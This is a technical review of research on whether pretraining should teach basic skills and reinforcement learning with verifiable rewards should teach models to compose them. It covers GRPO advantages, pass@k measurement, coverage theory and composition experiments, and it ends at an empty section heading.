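# Basic skills in pretraining, advanced skills through reinforcement learning: the evidence for the two-stage recipe

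## The claim and the training stages behind it

Developers usually train a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers turn it into a system that follows instructions and solves problems. Since 2024, much of post-training has been reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more frequent.

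Research from 2025 and 2026 proposes that pretraining should teach a model basic skills, such as single arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning should then teach the model to combine those skills into advanced ones that also work on problems unlike the training problems. If this is right, a developer whose model fails at hard problems should find out which basic skill the model lacks, and pay for text that teaches that skill, before paying for more reinforcement learning.

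### From text prediction to checked answers

During pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, the model samples a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Because of the sampling, the same model can solve a problem on one try and fail on the next, and reinforcement learning depends on that variation.

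The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI has published every step of their training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of mid-training, then 50 or 100 billion tokens to train the model on long documents. For the version with 32 billion parameters, these steps took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and all of post-training took about nine days.

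Mid-training continues next-token prediction on narrower, selected data, typically mathematics, code and worked answers to instructions. *OctoThinker* (2025) reportedly traces the term to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024, and Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that it has no standard definition. They use it for training that mixes specialised data with general text, and call the training continued pretraining when it includes no general text. Other authors use "continued pretraining" for all mid-training. The Olmo 3 team included instructions and written-out reasoning in its mid-training data to prepare the model for the later stages. So a skill that a model "has from pretraining" may well come from data that somebody chose with reinforcement learning in mind.

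Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next in most pipelines. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but the text now consists of example answers to prompts, which it learns to imitate. In a variant called rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model generates the examples itself. It answers each problem several times, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. RFT is important to the argument because it can use the same problems and checker as reinforcement learning but still trains the model only by imitation.

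In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own scored attempts without being shown a solution. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. The method modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model that had learned people's preferences scored each answer. RLVR replaces that second model with a fixed check, such as whether the final number matches or whether a program passes its tests. A generator produces complete attempts (rollouts), and a trainer updates the model on them. The generator takes most of the time and energy, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the resources that went into Olmo 3.

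Developers order these stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) sets out the sequence for several open models. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer), then RLVR. Apertus 1.5 had its reinforcement learning before DPO, and the RL-Zero line of Olmo 3 went straight from next-token prediction to reinforcement learning, with no SFT. In this report, "base model" therefore means the model as it stands when reinforcement learning begins. Many papers reserve the term for a model without any fine-tuning, but some of the best-known experiments on the recipe start from models that have already been fine-tuned.

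### How GRPO turns marks into learning

The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward μ is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation σ measures how far the rewards spread around that mean. For k correct attempts in a group of G it equals √(k(G − k))/G, here √(2 × 6)/8 = 0.433. An attempt with reward R then receives a score, its advantage:

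A = (R − μ) / σ

The two correct attempts get (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and the six wrong ones get (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score, so the update raises the probability of everything in a correct attempt and lowers the probability of everything in a wrong one, including any sound steps. Other terms in the algorithm limit how far the model can drift. A correct attempt scores higher when fewer attempts succeed; it gets +2.65 if it is the only correct one in eight, but only +0.38 if seven of the eight are correct. RFT discards wrong attempts instead of giving them negative scores, and it trains on a batch of answers from an earlier version of the model, whereas GRPO draws fresh attempts as the model changes.

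If all eight attempts at a problem fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) give the probability of such a unanimous group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of attempts and p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, a group of eight is unanimous about 66% of the time. For a problem it solves one time in a thousand, the figure is 99%. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, they put the share of unanimous groups of eight at 44%.

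*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that dividing by σ makes a problem's weight depend on its difficulty, and the Dr. GRPO variant omits the division. Bay and Yearick work out that, other things equal, the update from one problem is proportional to σ with the division and to σ² without it. A problem with one success in eight attempts thus counts 66% as much as an evenly split one under GRPO, and 44% as much under Dr. GRPO. A third variant, DAPO, discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. These choices change how much a model learns from problems it can barely solve, which are the problems the two-stage recipe is about.

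### A basic skill, a composition and four claims

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argued that basic skills should come first. Their toy task, which uses small functions that transform strings of characters, illustrates the terms. The function func_16 deletes any character that repeats the one before it, so "aab" becomes "ab". The function func_15 puts each character between guillemets, so "ab" becomes "«a»«b»". Predicting either function's output is a basic skill (also called an "atomic skill" or "primitive"), meaning a single operation or piece of knowledge that a study treats as indivisible. Predicting func_15(func_16("aab")) requires composition, in which the result of one skill feeds the next. Here, func_16 turns "aab" into "ab", which func_15 turns into "«a»«b»".

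Reversing the order of the functions, to func_16(func_15("aab")), changes the answer to "«a»«a»«b»", because the guillemets separate the two a's and nothing is deleted. A model could apply each function correctly on its own and still get this wrong. Since the names give no hint of what the functions do, a model that has never learned func_16 cannot infer its effect from the question. Real mathematics has no such clear list of indivisible operations, a limitation that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

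They hypothesize that once next-token training has given a model the basic skills for a task, reinforcement learning with a suitable incentive can teach it to compose them into new skills. They draw on the psychologist John R. Anderson, who described in his 1982 article *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* how people build new skills from old ones. *Health Information Literacy and Competencies of Information Age Students*, which uses the same theory for another purpose, lists its three stages. A learner first holds knowledge as facts, then compiles it into procedures, partly through a process Anderson called composition, and finally performs the skill fluently. The analogy is loose because Anderson's composition merges steps that a person has often performed in sequence into one faster step, while a model in these experiments may still write out every step and learn only to chain the steps correctly.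 The human case is a reason to run the experiment on language models, but it is weak evidence of the result.

The recipe bundles together four claims, and any of them could fail without the others:

1. Reinforcement learning needs the basic skills to be present in the base model.
2. Given those skills, rewarding correct compositions produces abilities that the base model lacked.
3. Supervised training on the same compositions generalises less well.
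4. The gains carry over to out-of-distribution (OOD) problems, which differ from the training problems in some stated way.

The rival view is that RLVR only increases the frequency of correct answers that the base model already produces occasionally, without widening the range of problems the model can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) came to this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* after finding that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions when both get many attempts per problem.

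The two camps disagree mainly about claim 2. Someone who holds that RLVR only amplifies the base model's abilities will accept claim 1, since on that view every skill comes from the base model. So even a clean experiment in which reinforcement learning fails because the model lacks basic skills is no evidence against amplification.

Claim 1 also has a strong form, that prior basic skills are strictly necessary, and a weak form, that a model without them could eventually learn a complex operation but would waste nearly all its attempts before the first success. Yuan and colleagues expressly do not claim the strong form, and they leave open whether reinforcement learning at a larger scale could acquire the basic skills and the compositions together. They argue for the usual order because random exploration is an inefficient way to discover a complex operation. The arithmetic of unanimous groups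 supports only the weak form.

The result for claim 3 may depend on whose answers the supervised training uses. RFT trains the model on its own answers, while distillation trains it on those of a stronger model. Yue and colleagues argue that distillation, unlike RLVR, can teach the student reasoning patterns it did not have, so distillation might still work even if RFT does poorly.

### Measuring what a model can solve

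Testing claim 2 requires some way to tell whether the base model lacked an ability or merely used it unreliably. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that the field still uses. One samples n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

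pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. With ten attempts, two of them correct, and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 selections, of which C(8, 5) = 56 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, which gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. The score on a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

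At k = 1, pass@k is ordinary average accuracy. At large k, it indicates whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. If a base model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, it has about a 92% chance of finding a correct answer within 128 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises by 58 points, while pass@128 rises only from 0.92 to nearly 1. This is amplification, because the model could already solve the problem and now does so more reliably. A second problem might be one that the base model solves once in a million attempts, which gives a pass@128 of about 0.0001. If training raises that success rate to 10%, pass@1 rises by only ten points, but pass@128 rises to nearly 1. Judged by pass@1 alone, the first change looks much larger than the second.

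In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) count only gains at pass@128 as true gains in capability. They argue that both sides of the debate over whether RL adds new capability can be right, each about a different range of problems.

Using a large k also causes problems. Coverage, the amount of probability that the base model gives to complete, correct answers, is almost never exactly zero, and Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large. Saying that the base model lacked an ability therefore means that it did not succeed within a certain number of attempts, and the claim should include that number.

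Lucky guesses are another problem, because a model can reach the right number in mathematics by bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Yue and colleagues checked some of the solutions by hand. Zhang and colleagues wrote their problems so that software could also check the reasoning, and they accept an answer only if every step is right. Lucky successes are less likely in programming, where the code must pass a set of tests.

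The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, also matters. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, so comparing two models at one fixed temperature may not show either at its best for every k.

### Kinds of out-of-distribution test

"Generalises out of distribution" can mean at least four things, and authors do not always say which they mean. The test problems may require longer chains of operations than those in training. Zhang and colleagues, for example, pretrain one set of models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations and test them on problems with up to 20. The test problems may instead combine operations in new ways, without longer chains. Yuan and colleagues divide their 25 string functions into two sets, use compositions from one set for reinforcement learning, and test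 on compositions from the other.

A new surface setting keeps the computation the same but changes the story around it, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. The most ambitious test uses a different domain. Yuan and colleagues train their models on strings with reinforcement learning, then test them on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given integers into an expression that equals a target number.

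Success on one kind of test is weak evidence about the others. A model might learn to nest functions more deeply and still fail to recognize the same structure in a story about a school. Failure can also mislead, particularly on tests of depth, because small errors compound. A model that performs each operation correctly 90% of the time, and chains them flawlessly, will complete four operations without error about 66% of the time and eight about 43% of the time. Falling accuracy on longer problems may therefore reflect unreliable basic skills rather than an inability to combine them. Transfer to another domain also depends on claim 1, because the model needs the new domain's basic skills before it can combine them.

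Whether a test problem counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) also depends on which training data it is compared with. Yuan and colleagues compare test problems with those used in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues compare them with the pretraining data, so they count problems with 11 to 14 operations as OOD even in runs where reinforcement learning practises exactly that range. For most released models, outsiders cannot make the comparison with pretraining because the developers do not release the data. One reason Ettinger and colleagues give for publishing theirs is that test problems can appear in the mid-training data, in which case an apparent gain from reinforcement learning may be partly recall.

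## Theory: why reinforcement learning depends on its starting point

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^G

On a hard problem, the probability p that a sampled answer is correct is tiny, and the number of answers sampled, G, is usually modest, so the chance of learning anything from the problem is roughly G times p. At the start of training, the base model determines p.

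### How reliable skills strengthen the signal

Suppose a task needs three basic skills. The model attempts the right combination 1% of the time, and when it does, it performs each skill correctly 90% of the time. Its chance of success on each attempt is then p = 0.01 × 0.9³ = 0.0073, so about one in 18 groups of eight attempts contains a success the model can learn from. If each skill is only 30% reliable, p falls to 0.00027, and only about one group in 463 contains a success.

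Tripling the reliability of each skill thus multiplies p by 27. For a task with ten skills, it would multiply p by about 59,000. But p also depends on how often the model attempts the right combination of skills. The weaker model would match the stronger one if it attempted that combination 27% of the time instead of 1%.

The calculation assumes that the skills succeed or fail independently of one another and of the choice of combination. Real errors probably cluster, because a model that misreads a problem is likely to get the later steps wrong too. If the three 30% skills always succeeded or failed together, p would be 0.003 and 2.4% of groups would contain a success, about eleven times as many as under independence. Using an average p can have the opposite effect and overstate how many groups contain a success. A mean p of 0.0073 could come from a set in which the model solves 1% of the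 problems most of the time and never solves the rest, and then only about 1% of groups would contain a success.

The reward also gives no credit for partial progress, so an attempt that gets two of the three skills right receives the same zero as one that gets none right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls such a reward sparse, because it is zero at every token except the last. The paper contrasts it with rewards for individual reasoning steps, which give the model more to learn from but require a way to judge each step.

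### The coverage principle

A developer preparing a base model cannot work out p for every future problem, and normally watches the next-token loss instead. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that this is the wrong number to watch. They define a "coverage profile":

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = Pr[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a complete response sampled from a reference distribution π (in pretraining, the distribution behind the data), and π̂ is the trained model. The profile is the share of responses to which the model gives a probability at least N times lower than π does, so a lower profile is better. For example, if a certain proof has a probability of 10% under π and 0.01% under the model, the ratio is 1,000, and the proof is counted in the profile at N = 100 but not at N = 10,000.

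Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling, in which the model answers N times and a checker picks the best answer, works if and only if the shortfall in coverage is small. They have no such proof for reinforcement learning. They cite evidence that current methods can fail without coverage, and say that the minimal conditions for success are unknown.

The paper's main theorem explains why next-token prediction tends to produce coverage. It assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly. Then, with high probability, the model that gives the training data the highest probability has a coverage shortfall no larger than the sum of two terms, up to a constant factor. Both terms shrink as the number of training examples grows. The first depends on how many finely distinguishable models the class contains, and it also shrinks in proportion to 1/log N as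 the allowed number of attempts, N, rises. The second depends only on coarse differences between models and accounts for responses too rare to have appeared in the training data. Neither term depends explicitly on response length.

The next-token loss behaves differently because it is an average. Minimising it amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the mean of the logarithm of the same ratio π/π̂. This mean can be low even when the ratio is very large for a few responses. For example, a model A that puts half its probability on nonsense might give every response in the data half the probability it should. Its KL divergence is 0.69, but at N = 100 its shortfall is zero. Model B is nearly perfect on 95% of responses but gives the other 5% a thousandth of the probability it should. Its divergence is 0.30, so it has the better loss, but its shortfall is 5%. If the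 hard solutions are in that 5%, model A is the better place to start reinforcement learning.

Chen, Huang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. The KL divergence improved steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N.

Length causes a separate problem because the divergence for a whole response can grow in proportion to its length, even in a model with a single parameter. The best general bound relating divergence to coverage implies that best-of-N needs about exp(KL/ε) attempts to reduce the failure rate to ε. With a divergence of 10 and a target of 10%, that is e^100 attempts, which is useless as a forecast. On the graph task, best-of-N succeeded despite large divergences.

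Nobody can compute the coverage profile for real pretraining data, since that would require the true probability of every text. The paper proposes a tournament for choosing between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). It compares each checkpoint with every other, counting the held-out examples to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose largest count is smallest. On the graph task, this method selected checkpoints with better pass@N than choosing by KL divergence did.

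The most important assumption for the two-stage recipe is that the data themselves cover the task. If the data distribution produces a correct response 10% of the time, a shortfall of ε at N/10 becomes an error of about 10ε on the task. If it produces one only 0.1% of the time, the multiplier is 1,000, and a shortfall of one in a thousand could still mean failing the task completely. Good coverage of the data as a whole therefore doesn't ensure good coverage of a skill that is rare in them.

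### What better exploration can and cannot save

A developer could also compensate for a weak base model by sampling more. In the example with three skills, the developer would need about 95 attempts with the 90% skills to have an even chance of at least one success, and about 2,570 with the 30% skills. A better algorithm might search for a success instead of relying on chance. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) work out how much that could help in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*

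They count two costs separately: how many responses the algorithm has checked, and how many it samples from the model. Their coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between the probability under the best achievable model and the probability under the base model. Informally, it is the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance. "Best achievable" includes a penalty of strength β for drifting from the base model. With R as the largest possible reward, any algorithm in their framework needs, up to constant factors, at least

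min{ C, exp(R/β) }

samples. The second term is there because a strong penalty keeps the best achievable model close to the base model, so there is less to find.

The number of checks does not have to grow with C. An existing algorithm that seeks out informative responses needs few checks even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues give another algorithm, SpannerSampling, that also needs few checks and whose number of samples is polynomial in C. Good exploration can therefore save a lot of time or money when checks are slow or expensive, as with experiments or human judges. In RLVR, checks usually take little computation, so the computation needed to generate attempts matters most, and exploration cannot remove it.

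They also show that, under additional assumptions, an algorithm that explores step by step can get around this because it needs coverage only of individual tokens, not of whole responses. This could greatly reduce the trial and error needed. If a task requires three skills, and the model has already chosen the right combination but succeeds at each skill 30% of the time, it needs about 37 attempts on average to complete the whole task. If a checker could approve each step before the model took the next, it would need about ten attempts at single steps.

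These theorems apply to a simplified model with fixed internal features, roughly a language model in which only the last layer is trained. Real reinforcement learning can change the features too. The lower bound is a reason to expect trouble when coverage is poor, but we can't use it to predict how many samples a particular run will need.

### Answers with zero probability

Foster and colleagues quantify how hard it is to find rare answers. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, argue that no amount of sampling can find some answers. If the base model gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, it never samples that answer. On-policy training, in which the model learns only from its own current attempts, therefore never rewards that answer, and its probability stays at zero. So as k grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's.

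Taken literally, the theorem almost never applies to language models, because the softmax function that produces their probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and instead consider answers whose probability is below a small threshold, such as one in ten thousand, which a training run with a limited budget would rarely sample.

The theorem for this more realistic case is much weaker. It limits how probable such an answer can become after one update, given how far the model has already moved from the base model. With no deliberate exploration and the reward's influence set to its minimum, the limit is τ + √(2δ), where τ is a small tail threshold and δ is the permitted KL divergence from the base model. Even if δ is only 0.01, the second term is √0.02 ≈ 0.14, so the theorem allows an answer's probability to rise from one in ten thousand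 to 14%. To keep the limit near one in ten thousand, δ would have to be around five billionths.

A formula from the same paper shows how far pure amplification can go. In an idealised form of RLVR, training multiplies the weight of every correct answer by the same factor w and then rescales. If the correct answers had total probability c before, they have

wc / (1 − c + wc)

afterwards. With c = 0.001 and w = 1,000, the success rate rises from 0.1% to 50%. The relative probabilities of the different correct answers have not changed, so in that sense the model has learned no new solution. Yet its pass@128 has gone from 12% to practically 100%, which a researcher who counts gains at pass@128 as new capability would record as a large one.

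Sampling cannot easily show whether a model is unable to produce an answer. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, or about one in 2,700, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is slightly higher than the weaker model's success rate in the three-skill example.

Another objection is that an answer can become more likely even if the model never samples it. The zero-probability argument treats each answer separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all problems, so an update that rewards success on one problem shifts the probabilities on others. The weaker model could, for example, practise its skills one at a time. At a 30% success rate on single-skill problems, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 94% of the time, which gives the model plenty to learn from. If this practice raised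 all three skills to 90%, and the improvement carried over to the combined task, the share of useful groups on that task would rise from 0.2% to 5.7% before the model had ever solved it.

So easy problems can make harder ones reachable, but only if success on them improves something needed to solve the harder ones. Sharing parameters across prompts does not guarantee this. The models that Foster and colleagues analyze also share parameters across all prompts, and the lower bound holds even for an algorithm that may sample from any updated version of the model. Whether training on easy problems helps with harder ones depends on which problems the developer supplies and on how the model represents them.

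### A proof that covers both stages

The results so far either take the base model as given or cover only pretraining. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) analyses the two stages in sequence, on a task simple enough for proofs.

The model receives d numbers, each +1 or −1, and must output their product, called the parity. A fraction q of the training examples show the work as a list of running products. For the input +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the running products are +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, and the last one is the answer. The other examples give only the answer, −1. Each step in the list is a single multiplication, which is easy to learn. Researchers believe that the number of examples needed to learn to produce the answer in one step grows exponentially with d.

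The first theorem shows that, after next-token prediction, the model gives a long, correct answer with probability close to q and otherwise gives a short answer that is right half the time. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, the model does no better than chance when q is below 1/3 and is always right when q is above it. The threshold comes from the second token. When the first output equals the first input, the chance that a long answer is under way is 2q/(1 + q), which exceeds one half only if q is above 1/3. At q = 0.25 this chance is 0.4, so the greedy model stops after one token even though it has learned how to continue.

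The second stage uses STaR, an algorithm that repeats rejection fine-tuning (RFT) in rounds, each time on fresh answers from the updated model. All the long answers survive the check and half the short ones do not, so the odds of a long answer double in every round:

qₙ₊₁ = 2qₙ / (1 + qₙ)

Starting from q = 0.25, one round raises the share of long answers to 0.4, and greedy decoding then succeeds every time. Starting from q = 0.01, this takes six rounds. The second theorem bounds the total number of training steps by a polynomial in d, provided the long examples are not exponentially rare. As long answers become rarer, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically, but each round needs more training.

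The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The model is a chain of linear predictors, every long demonstration is correct, both stages use the same task, and the checker examines the running products as well as the final answer. Because STaR is a form of RFT, the second theorem cannot support the claim that reinforcement learning generalises better than RFT.

Experiments with transformers relax some of these assumptions. With 50 inputs and q = 0.25, a transformer was still guessing under greedy decoding after about ten million examples of next-token prediction. Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to GRPO with a reward for the final answer only, and accuracy rose quickly to 100% as the answers grew from one token to 50. When they switched too early, the answers grew longer but the model sometimes failed to generalise. Next-token prediction alone eventually solved the task with 11 or 12 inputs,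 so it failed at 50 because it had too few examples, not because the model lacked capacity.

The jump from 50% to 100% fits the definition of amplification, though it looks like a new ability under greedy decoding. Before any reinforcement learning, the model produced a complete, correct working in a quarter of its sampled attempts, so eight attempts contained at least one about 90% of the time.

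The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on multiplication problems, some of which included the full schoolbook working. For most number lengths and proportions of worked examples, reinforcement learning with GRPO quickly improved the models once they had begun to learn from the worked examples. In the hardest case, with seven-digit numbers and working in 10% of examples, none of three models learned the schoolbook method during pretraining, and reinforcement learning then failed too.

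Tsilivis and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, a released model, after fine-tuning it on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included the reasoning. With GRPO, its accuracy quickly matched and then exceeded that of a model fine-tuned on examples that all included full reasoning. By the end, its answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. They suggest that the model first recovered what the fine-tuning data contained and later drew on its pretraining. This is a hypothesis, since they did not control the contents of the pretraining data.

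### Complete solutions and separate skills

In all of this work, learning depends on how often the base model produces something worth rewarding. This is good support for the weak form of claim 1, that poor coverage makes reinforcement learning very inefficient. But none of these theorems proves the more specific claim the recipe needs, that teaching basic skills separately creates enough coverage of their combinations. Chen, Huang and colleagues start from data that already cover the task, and Foster and colleagues treat coverage as a given quantity. The parity data contain complete worked solutions, so the model is trained on chained multiplications from the start.

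The example with three skills has the same gap. Better teaching raised the reliability of each skill from 30% to 90%, but the 1% chance of attempting the right combination was an assumption. If that chance were one in a million, a model with perfect skills would still succeed in only about eight groups per million, and more practice on the separate skills could not raise that rate. A model might learn a general habit of combining operations from the rest of its pretraining text, or it might need examples of composition. Testing this requires teaching a model the separate skills, withholding their combinations, and checking whether reinforcement learning begins to improve it.

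## Experiments that teach basic skills to an existing model first

Two groups have taught a model separate skills without showing it how they combine, then tried reinforcement learning on the combinations. Yuan and colleagues used the string functions described earlier. *From Atomic to Composite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) used invented facts that the model had to either remember or read. Both groups fine-tuned a released model instead of pretraining a new one, so the base model for reinforcement learning was already fine-tuned.

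### Twenty-five functions with meaningless names

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They showed it the Python code of one function and a string of 3 to 10 characters, and asked it to predict the output by reasoning, without writing code. They generated 50,000 such problems, sampled ten answers to each, dropped the problems that the model always solved and kept the correct answers to the rest. Then they deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples, about 116,000 in all. This is RFT, except that the model wrote its answers with the function's definition in view but had to learn to reproduce them from its name alone.

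In the second stage, the model does not see the function definitions. The test compositions use only functions held out from this stage. A problem's level is the number of functions in it. Three reinforcement learning runs started from the same model. One used 50,000 single-function problems (Level 1), one used 50,000 two-function problems (Level 2), and one used an equal mixture. The model made 16 attempts at each problem and earned a reward only when the final string was correct. The paper's main text names GRPO as the algorithm, while the appendix names DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

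One of the Level 3 test problems is func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). First, func_2 deletes the vowels, which leaves "htk". Then func_14 doubles each character to give "hhttkk", and func_10 alternates lower and upper case, so the answer is "hHtTkK". A model trained only with RFT analysed a single function, confused func_14 with func_10, and answered "hToEk". The model trained on single functions with reinforcement learning applied func_2 and func_10 but skipped func_14, and answered "hTk". The model trained with reinforcement learning on two-function problems answered correctly, although it had never trained on three functions at once. It first doubled the letters of the original string, vowels included, then corrected the order and repeated the whole calculation several times.

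The task is slightly less tidy than the description suggests. Joining two strings also counts as a function, so some Level 2 problems just put two outputs side by side. The 25 functions also include three pairs that behave identically under different names (for example, two functions repeat a string n times), so a held-out function may have had a duplicate in the training set. The duplicates probably matter little, because the model has to learn what each name means separately.

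### Rewarding one function or two

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy at Level 1 to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% at Level 2 and near zero at Levels 3 to 6. Practising the basic skills made them more reliable without teaching the model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern for operations on data structures, where reinforcement learning on isolated skills was not enough to teach models to compose them.

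Rewarding two-function problems had a much larger effect. On functions that the model had never combined in training, accuracy reached 64% at Level 2. It rose from about 5% to about 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4. The mixture of one-function and two-function problems also produced strong gains at these levels.

So for this task, teaching the skills separately did give reinforcement learning enough to start from. The starting model did not need to be good at two-function problems. If it solved them on only 10% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts would still contain at least one success 81% of the time. But those early successes may have depended on pretraining. Although the functions were new to Llama, its pretraining data surely included a great deal of code with nested function calls, so it had almost certainly encountered the idea of feeding one function's output into another.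 Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that when an experiment starts from a large pretrained model, it is hard to separate learning to compose from amplifying patterns of composition that pretraining already supplied.

Yuan and colleagues also ran six rounds of RFT on the same two-function problems. In each round, the updated model made new attempts and was trained on the correct ones. The model reached 15% at Level 2 and never exceeded 2.6% at Level 3, compared with 64% and 27% for reinforcement learning on the same problems.

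This failure is striking because repeated RFT was enough to learn parity in the proof by Tsilivis and colleagues. One difference is that their checker checked the working as well as the answer, while the string task checks only the final string. A correct final string can follow a muddled explanation, which RFT then trains the model to imitate. GRPO compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem, so a bad habit that is more common among the failures becomes less likely. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw this in a symbol-rewriting task where software could classify every step. RFT produced many invalid shortcuts, while GRPO increasingly favoured valid ones.

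That explanation may well apply to the string functions, but the comparison there changes several things at once. The reinforcement learning run draws new attempts after every update instead of once per round, and its learning rate is a twentieth of that used for RFT. For a model that imitates its own answers, the result supports claim 3, that supervised training on compositions generalises less well. It doesn't show how the model would have done with clean worked solutions from a stronger model.

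### A new skill or a more frequent one?

To test whether training had given the model a new ability or only made it more reliable, Yuan and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. At Levels 1 and 2, the starting model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary benchmarks. On harder problems the gap widened, and at Level 5 it went from about 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. The researchers call this clear evidence of a new skill.

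The widening alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the idealised amplification described earlier can also produce it. If the starting model solves a problem on 0.01% of attempts, and training multiplies the weight of its correct answers by 400, the trained model leads by about 4 points with one attempt and about 90 points with 1,024. The gap would close only after tens of thousands of attempts. The measurement does show that 1,024 attempts were not enough for the starting model to catch up.

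A better argument is that the model never attempted a Level 5 problem during reinforcement learning, so it was never rewarded for a complete answer to one. Training must have strengthened something more general, such as a habit of finding the innermost function and working outwards. This counts against the narrow version of the amplification view, in which training only raises the probability of complete answers the model could already produce. It doesn't rule out a broader version, in which the model learned the general habit in pretraining but used it too rarely.

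The kinds of mistake also changed. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the answers to Level 3 problems. For the starting model, the RFT model and the model rewarded on single functions, more than half of the answers ignored the composition and more than 35% misunderstood its structure. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, no answers ignored the composition, 28.1% were correct, and the most common failure was an error in a single function, at 55%. The scheme counts a single-function error only if the model handled the nesting correctly, so the earlier models may have made many such errors that the classification does not show.

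Accuracy at Level 3 was also lower than expected from the basic skills. A model that applied each function correctly 90% of the time and chained them perfectly would solve 73% of three-function problems. To score only 28% with perfect chaining, it would have to be right about 66% of the time on each function. The model may apply functions much less reliably in the middle of a composition, where the string is often longer because some functions double or mirror it. The first stage taught the functions on inputs of at most 10 characters.

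The early mistakes may also have come from the first stage, which trained Llama on more than 100,000 answers that each dealt with one function and then stopped. After that training, the model might well stop after one function when given three. If the original Llama was better at following nested calls, then some of the gain from reinforcement learning came from repairing damage done by the fine-tuning. Giving the original model nested calls with all the definitions in the prompt would help to settle this, but the experiment has no such comparison.

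### Why other studies might see only amplification

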